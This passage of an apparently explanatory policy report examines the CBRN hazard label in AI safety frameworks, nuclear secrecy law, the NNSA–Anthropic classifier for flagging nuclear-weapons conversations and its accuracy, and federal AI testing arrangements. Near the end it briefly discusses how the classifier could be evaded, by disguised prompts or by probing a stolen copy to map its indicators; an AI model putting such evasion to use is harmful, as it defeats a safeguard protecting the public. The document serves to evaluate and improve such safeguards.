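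Under California's law, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues found it unclear what would count as a violation. Regulators could enforce a precise radiological threshold but not a promise to continue research. The law could therefore discourage companies from setting the separate thresholds that would make the law's four-part label meaningful.

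### The case for one category and the case for four

The best argument for a single category is that it prompts developers to test all four hazards. Amazon's framework names all four, its researchers tested all four, and they found material uplift where few developers were testing. If Amazon had tested only biology, as it had for an earlier model, it would have found none. A familiar four-letter label also makes it easier to notice when a list drops a hazard by accident or without explanation, as the White House commitments of 2023 may have done with nuclear weapons.

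A single category also avoids disputes over how to classify a hazard. A developer with separate thresholds would have to decide whether ricin is chemical or biological, or count it twice. Some specialists work on more than one of the hazards, and Amazon's radiological and nuclear panels overlapped for example.

A single CBRN threshold is easy to read and to explain to a board, but it saves less work than it seems to, because the company still needs four sets of experts and scenarios to support it, unless it bases the threshold on only one of the hazards. The widely used label helps a regulator quickly find the relevant section of each framework, but it is less useful for comparing companies because those sections use different attackers, baselines and levels of harm.

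The first argument for four categories is empirical. Gupta and colleagues concluded that "each domain must be evaluated independently", because general benchmarks could not have predicted the pattern they found. Two pairs would not be enough either. OpenAI groups biology with chemistry and nuclear with radiological weapons, but in the Amazon study the members of each pair differed sharply on at least one measure.

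Judging each hazard separately also lets developers tailor safeguards to it. In 2023 OpenAI gave this as a reason for keeping cybersecurity apart from CBRN, since tailored measures would reduce the need for "broader, more disruptive actions". The same reasoning applies within CBRN. One step OpenAI recommends for a model at its Critical biological level is supporting pandemic preparedness, which would not help against stolen radioactive sources. If a model is dangerous only in the radiological domain, restricting its answers about viruses would inconvenience medical researchers without making anyone safer.

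The main objection to four categories is cost. Amazon's study needed hundreds of participants to cover the four hazards, and its radiological groups were still fairly small. Amazon would not have saved money by screening every hazard with a cheap test and running a full study only on those it flagged, because the study's simpler test of expert-level instruction flagged all four.

A workable compromise is for developers to use CBRN as a checklist, assess each hazard separately, and apply safeguards to any that crosses its own threshold. This keeps the coverage that makes the label valuable and satisfies the new laws. Developers would also have to admit when they can't reach a conclusion, which may be most of the time for nuclear weapons, since much of the knowledge needed for a proper test is secret.

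## Secret nuclear knowledge and the partnerships with national laboratories

The nuclear part of CBRN testing has depended on the NNSA, the US nuclear weapons agency, and on the Energy Department's national laboratories. US law makes much of the knowledge about nuclear weapons secret, no matter who works it out, so a company cannot simply write its own questions and hire experts to check the answers, as it can when testing a model's knowledge of viruses.

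### Information that starts out secret

The legal category for secret nuclear knowledge is Restricted Data, which Congress created in 1946 and redefined in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines it as all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is information that the government has declassified or removed from the category.

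Most government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment it is created, or "born secret" as lawyers call it. It stays secret until the government releases it. The law, reproduced in CounselStack's *42 U.S.C. § 2162*, allows release if publication poses no "undue risk to the common defense and security". Read literally, the law applies even to a student or journalist who has never seen a classified document.

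The government has tested that reading in court only once. In 1979 the Energy Department sued the magazine The Progressive to stop it from publishing an article by the activist Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had written it from public sources. A judge granted a temporary injunction, but the case ended without settling whether the government can suppress such an article.

A language model also works from public sources. If it combined them into a correct account of something the government had never released, its answer might be Restricted Data. The 1979 case gives little guidance on this. The Biden administration evidently considered the possibility, because in a 2024 memorandum it asked the Energy Department to recommend, after testing a model, any action needed to prevent "unauthorized disclosure of restricted data."

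Secrecy hinders every stage of a test. Without access to Restricted Data, a developer doesn't know which details separate a workable design from a merely plausible one, so it cannot write the most informative questions or mark the answers. Asking an official to mark them doesn't solve the problem, because telling a company that its model got a secret detail right would confirm the detail. A security clearance helps only partly, since people with the Energy Department's Q clearance may see Restricted Data only if they need it for their work. OpenAI faced these limits when it tested its o1 model without any Restricted Data.

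Biology has no equivalent law. Researchers publish most of what they learn about pathogens, and the government tries to influence them mainly by persuasion. In the same 2024 memorandum, Biden told the National Science Foundation to bring universities and publishers together to write "voluntary best practices" for publishing biological and chemical data and computational models that someone could misuse. Some information about biological threats is classified, including intelligence about particular groups and states, but a developer can test a model's capabilities in biology quite thoroughly without it.

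For radiological weapons, secrecy is a weaker reason to involve the state. The definition of Restricted Data does not mention the radioactive sources these weapons would use. Government experts may still know more than anyone else about how people have tried to steal such sources.

### How the NNSA and Anthropic built a classifier

The NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot programme that ran until February 2025. Axios reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The setting mattered because the testers' questions could reveal secrets. Inside a secure system, NNSA staff could ask Claude questions they could not have typed into the public version, and could keep both the questions and the answers.

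After about a year of this, the NNSA and Anthropic started work on a safeguard. Anthropic describes the process in these steps:

1. The NNSA used what it had learned from red teaming to write a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may be about developing a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to see it.
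2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones much as a spam filter sorts email.
3. Starting from examples supplied by the NNSA, Anthropic generated synthetic prompts, some concerning and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier.
4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

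FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the NNSA and Anthropic used more than 300 synthetic prompts. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that the company had not used real conversations because it wanted to protect users' privacy. Anthropic considered the division between the two organisations harder to overcome than any technical problem. The NNSA could not show Anthropic its secrets, and Anthropic would not show the NNSA its users' conversations, so they worked with synthetic prompts instead.

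Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, when it was already running on part of Claude's traffic. The company planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum.

Red teaming can show whether Claude is able to give dangerous help, while the classifier only estimates whether a conversation is an attempt to get it. Anthropic has published figures for the classifier but not the findings of the red teaming, so the public knows much more about the classifier than about what dangerous help Claude could give.

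### What 96% accuracy means

In preliminary testing on synthetic prompts, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms. It labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* noted that the classifier labelled 5.2% of the harmful conversations as harmless.

These three figures together reveal roughly how many of the test prompts were harmful, which Anthropic did not state. Call that share p. Since the only errors were missed harmful prompts,

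accuracy = 1 − 0.052p = 0.962

and p is 0.038 / 0.052, or about 73%. If there were exactly 300 prompts, about 219 were harmful and 81 harmless, and the classifier missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

Eighty-one harmless prompts are too few to establish that false alarms never happen. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless conversations would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting through 81 of them without a mistake. The test also contained far more weapons queries than real traffic does, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to how the classifier performs in use. Including that many was reasonable for measuring detection, because two or three harmful prompts would be too few to measure it well.

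Suppose people have a million conversations with a model about nuclear subjects, and one in 10,000 is harmful. This rate is an assumption chosen for the arithmetic, not an estimate. The classifier would catch about 95 of the 100 harmful conversations if it did as well as it did in the test. The next table shows the results at different false-alarm rates, which are also assumptions, except for the zero that Anthropic measured.

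| False-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.9% | 99.0% |
| 3.6% | 36,000 | 0.3% | 96.4% |

In the bottom row, the classifier is slightly more accurate than it was in Anthropic's test, yet only about one flag in 380 is correct. A classifier that labelled every conversation harmless would be 99.99% accurate. When harmful conversations are rare, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the accuracy, and a test with about 80 harmless prompts measures it least well.

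When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the deployed classifier wrongly flagged conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second tool, which has more context because it summarises several flagged conversations together. If such a check cleared 99% of the false alarms in the 1% row and kept every correct flag, about 100 false alarms would remain beside 95 correct flags, so about half of the flags a reviewer saw would be correct.

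Anthropic has less evidence that the classifier detects harmful conversations in real use. Some of its own red teamers, who did not know that the classifier was running, entered deliberately concerning prompts, and the classifier flagged them. This shows that it works outside the synthetic test, but a careful proliferator would try to look like an engineering student. No one can count the harmful conversations that the classifier misses unless another method finds them.

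The test figures are also uncertain, because Anthropic refined the classifier after the NNSA commented on its results and does not say whether the final figures came from new prompts. If it reused prompts that had guided the refinement, the figures would tend to be too favourable. The company called the testing preliminary. Even an imperfect filter may still be worth having if it causes legitimate users little inconvenience.

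### Biology at a nuclear weapons laboratory

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs, also worked with OpenAI, but on biology. OpenAI (2024) announced on 10 July that the laboratory's Bioscience Division would help it study whether GPT-4o, which could handle speech and images as well as text, made people better at laboratory work.

The planned uplift study would use harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. These might include inserting foreign genetic material into an organism, growing cells, and separating them in a centrifuge. The researchers would measure both accuracy and the rate at which people completed the tasks.

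OpenAI wanted to go beyond written tests, which do not measure hands-on skill. It also thought a novice who can point a camera at the equipment and ask what went wrong may learn faster than one who has to describe the problem in words. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) said that earlier evaluations had found a "mild uplift" from GPT-4 in information that could help create biological threats, but only in written tasks.

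The two announcements differ slightly on who would be tested. OpenAI wrote that the study would include both experts and novices, while Los Alamos mentioned only experts, even though its main stated worry was that AI would help non-experts. The difference matters because, as with the GPT-4 tests, results from experts are weak evidence about novices.

OpenAI mentioned the work again in posts in December 2025 and July 2026 but gave no results in either. The outcome of this biological study is therefore as hard for outsiders to judge as that of the NNSA's nuclear tests, even though no law makes information about growing cells secret from the moment it is created. OpenAI could describe the tasks publicly before the study began, which the NNSA could not have done with its most sensitive nuclear questions.

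By April 2026, OpenAI and Los Alamos were also using AI to design proteins and catalysts, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). A national laboratory can therefore assess a company's models while also using them.

### Who tests what in the federal government

In October 2024 Biden divided the testing of AI models among several agencies. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency NIST, the main point of contact for developers. The institute would lead voluntary, unclassified testing for risks including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models that act on their own. The memorandum excluded nuclear risk from the institute's testing and assigned the Energy Department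 to lead the testing for it.

| Risk | Lead for testing | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department, mainly through the NNSA | Classified and unclassified, including tests with Restricted Data |
| Chemical and biological | AI Safety Institute | Unclassified; several agencies to plan classified tests |
| Cyberattacks | AI Safety Institute, with the National Security Agency for secret work | Unclassified and classified |

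The NNSA received the most detailed instructions. It had 120 days to try to develop the ability to test models quickly and systematically. This included automated questions, a way for people to red-team models, and legal and technical arrangements for moving models securely into government facilities. The arrangements were to cover companies' private models, the government's own, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. The Energy Department then had to complete its first evaluation within 30 days of the NNSA receiving a model. Where appropriate, it was also supposed to test models after fine-tuning or other changes that might make them more capable.

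The government was at an earlier stage with chemistry and biology. Biden gave the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute 210 days to agree on a roadmap for classified tests, and the Energy Department 270 days to set up a pilot project. The roadmap had to include precautions so that nobody would mistake the tests for "offensive capability development". The United States has renounced biological weapons, and other countries could suspect it of breaking that commitment if it secretly tested whether AI helps people make them.

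The White House thus divided the CBRN hazards by which agency had the relevant knowledge and how secret that knowledge was. It gave the Energy Department responsibility for radiological as well as nuclear risks because the NNSA works on both, although knowledge about dirty bombs may be closer in secrecy to knowledge about chemical weapons.

Both deadlines fell in President Donald Trump's second term, the 120 days ending on 21 February 2025 and the 270 days on 21 July. Agencies nevertheless continued to coordinate. On 20 November 2024 the AI Safety Institute had announced an interagency group, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members as the institute itself, the Defense Department, the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National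 Institutes of Health. They agreed to work together on developing evaluation methods, assessing risks and red teaming.

TRAINS covered radiological and nuclear security as one area and chemical and biological security as another, alongside cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which continued to chair the group. By May 2026 TRAINS had participants from more than ten agencies.

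CAISI's own tests followed the division in Biden's memorandum. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) described CAISI as coordinating other agencies and assessing models for dual-use abilities in "cyber, chemical, and biological domains". It did not list nuclear or radiological risks there, but it listed the Energy Department as a member of TRAINS. Similarly, one of the six task groups in NIST's wider consortium of companies and researchers is called "Chemical and Biological Security" (ANSI, 2026).

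By October 2026 CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its partner Scale AI had published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose the subject. Experts selected 600 questions with both harmless and harmful uses, and evaluators with doctoral-level expertise reviewed them. Scale then tested about 30 frontier models. They were right about half the time, and the best was right about 67% of the time. The models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use.

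Like the nuclear tests, DualChem has private questions, but Scale withholds them because models can learn a published test. A private company could still write the questions, find people to check them and publish the average scores.

The government paid more attention to hacking in 2026. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reported in August that the White House had completed a voluntary framework for testing AI models' hacking abilities. Meanwhile, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year of the Genesis Mission, the department's programme for using AI in science.

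A political dispute also threatened the NNSA's relationship with Anthropic. According to PBS, Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand for unrestricted military use of its technology, and Trump ordered most agencies to stop using the company's AI. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, called Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Salem reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company and its uses of the company's technology. Red teaming a model involves using it, so an order like this could, for reasons unrelated to a model's danger, stop government scientists from testing it. Such an order would affect the classifier less because Anthropic can run it alone, but the NNSA would no longer update the list of indicators.

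### Did the CBRN label bring the laboratories in?

Some evidence suggests that AI companies went to nuclear laboratories partly because they had adopted the CBRN label. When the NNSA began testing Claude, Anthropic's safety policy covered all four hazards, so the company had committed to assessing a risk that it could not fully study. Biden's executive order of October 2023 also used the label and gave the national laboratories a role in evaluating models. OpenAI and Los Alamos both explained their biological study partly as support for that order.

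But other causes could have produced much the same partnerships.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | What it does not explain |
|---|---|---|
| The CBRN label | It put nuclear weapons on developers' lists and into Biden's 2023 order | Why the government later divided the four hazards among agencies |
| The laboratories' existing missions | The NNSA already worked on nonproliferation, and Los Alamos already had a Bioscience Division | Why companies that had no duty to take part agreed to do so |
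| Secrecy law | Only the state can run a complete nuclear test | The biological study at Los Alamos |
| Data, computing and staff | Los Alamos named all three as reasons for the laboratories to work with industry | Why the NNSA needed to test Claude in a top secret setting |
| Commercial interest | Developers were competing for government contracts | Why the NNSA wanted the tests |

Secrecy law and the NNSA's mission best explain the nuclear tests. Anthropic said it needed a partner because nuclear information is sensitive. Wendin Smith, the official who commented on the tests to Axios in 2024, was responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation at the NNSA, a job that included dealing with technology that might help someone build a bomb. Developers would have ended up at the same agency even if they had never heard of CBRN and had just listed "nuclear proliferation" as a risk.

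The laboratories' missions also explain why OpenAI's biological study took place at Los Alamos. The Energy and Commerce departments signed an agreement on AI in 2024, and according to the text published by the Department of Energy (2024), the Energy Department could already test AI systems for national security threats. In the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), NNSA administrator Jill Hruby called the department unique in combining science with national security. An agency has every reason to describe itself this way when responsibilities in a new field are being assigned, but Los Alamos did have biologists, laboratories and experience handling dangerous information in one place.

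Computing and commercial interest became more visible later. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) reports that the company had installed reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for researchers at three NNSA laboratories to share. It also describes an event at which more than 1,000 scientists from nine laboratories tried AI models on problems from their fields. The agreement's stated aim was to speed up science in areas such as fusion energy.

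OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) offered about 2,000 researchers $4 million worth of access to Codex, the company's coding tool. It also offered up to $10 million of other usage for $2.5 million, a 75% discount. Such offers may be public-spirited and may well benefit the scientists, but they are also a good way to win long-term customers. Anthropic had similar interests. In the month Axios reported the NNSA tests, it began a partnership with Palantir and Amazon to supply Claude to US intelligence agencies.

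The order of events at OpenAI is the best evidence that the label did not keep these relationships going. OpenAI dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from its capability thresholds in April 2025, then signed its agreement with the Energy Department that December and made its larger offer the following July. If the label had been the main reason to work with nuclear laboratories, the work should have shrunk once the company narrowed its category. Instead it grew, though mostly in science rather than risk testing.

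The CBRN label probably had its greatest effect at the start. It made nuclear weapons one of the first risks that developers and officials thought to test models for, when nobody had shown that models gave much help with them. After that, the law and the agencies' existing jobs largely determined who did the testing, and the companies had their own reasons to stay in the partnerships.

### Unpublished results and access to sensitive knowledge

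The most obvious objection to the NNSA's work is that outsiders have to take its results on trust. Anthropic told Axios in 2024 that it would share findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations, but it did not make them public. People outside the partnership therefore do not know whether Claude gave dangerous answers, how often, or whether later models did better or worse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues in general terms that people should not accept high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence", and the same objection applies to tests that only a government agency and a company can see.

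The reply is that a detailed report could do harm. If the NNSA published the questions that Claude answered correctly, it would confirm that those answers were right. Even from a list of the topics Claude did well on, a foreign weapons programme could learn what to ask it about.

This justifies keeping the questions and answers secret, but not everything about the tests. The NNSA could say which models it had tested, whether it had recommended changes and whether the developer had made them. Biden's memorandum required an annual assessment for the president that included a summary of each evaluation, any corrective action needed and a statement on whether the methods were adequate. Publishing an unclassified version of the last two items would tell the public quite a lot about the testing while revealing little about weapons.

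Anthropic could also be more open about the classifier without revealing any secrets. It could publish the number of harmless prompts in its test, the rate of false alarms in real traffic and the share of flags that reviewers confirmed. These figures describe the classifier's performance and wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. Precise figures for the conversations it missed would need more care, because they might encourage people to try to evade it.

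A different worry is that the partnerships give private companies sensitive knowledge. A list of risk indicators is less dangerous than a weapon design, but a reader could still infer from it which subjects the NNSA considers important. Anyone who stole the classifier might learn some of this by feeding it thousands of prompts and noting which ones it flagged. If every developer adopted the same approach, as Anthropic hopes, there would be more copies to steal.

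Anthropic answers that the NNSA chose what to include in the list and prepared it so that the company could receive it. The agency kept its remaining secrets, and testing inside a government system meant that it did not have to send the company its most sensitive questions. This division is sensible, and probably safer than letting each company build its own collection of nuclear weapons questions from public sources. But it depends on the NNSA having judged correctly how much the list reveals, another judgment that outsiders cannot check.

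The evaluation's independence is also open to question, because Anthropic built the classifier, generated the test prompts, announced the results and was seeking government business. The NNSA checked the labels, which makes the figures more credible than the company's word alone, but the agency was a partner in the project and shared the credit. A team with security clearances that had no part in building the classifier could test it on new prompts, including some written to look innocent, and publish only the detection and false-alarm rates.
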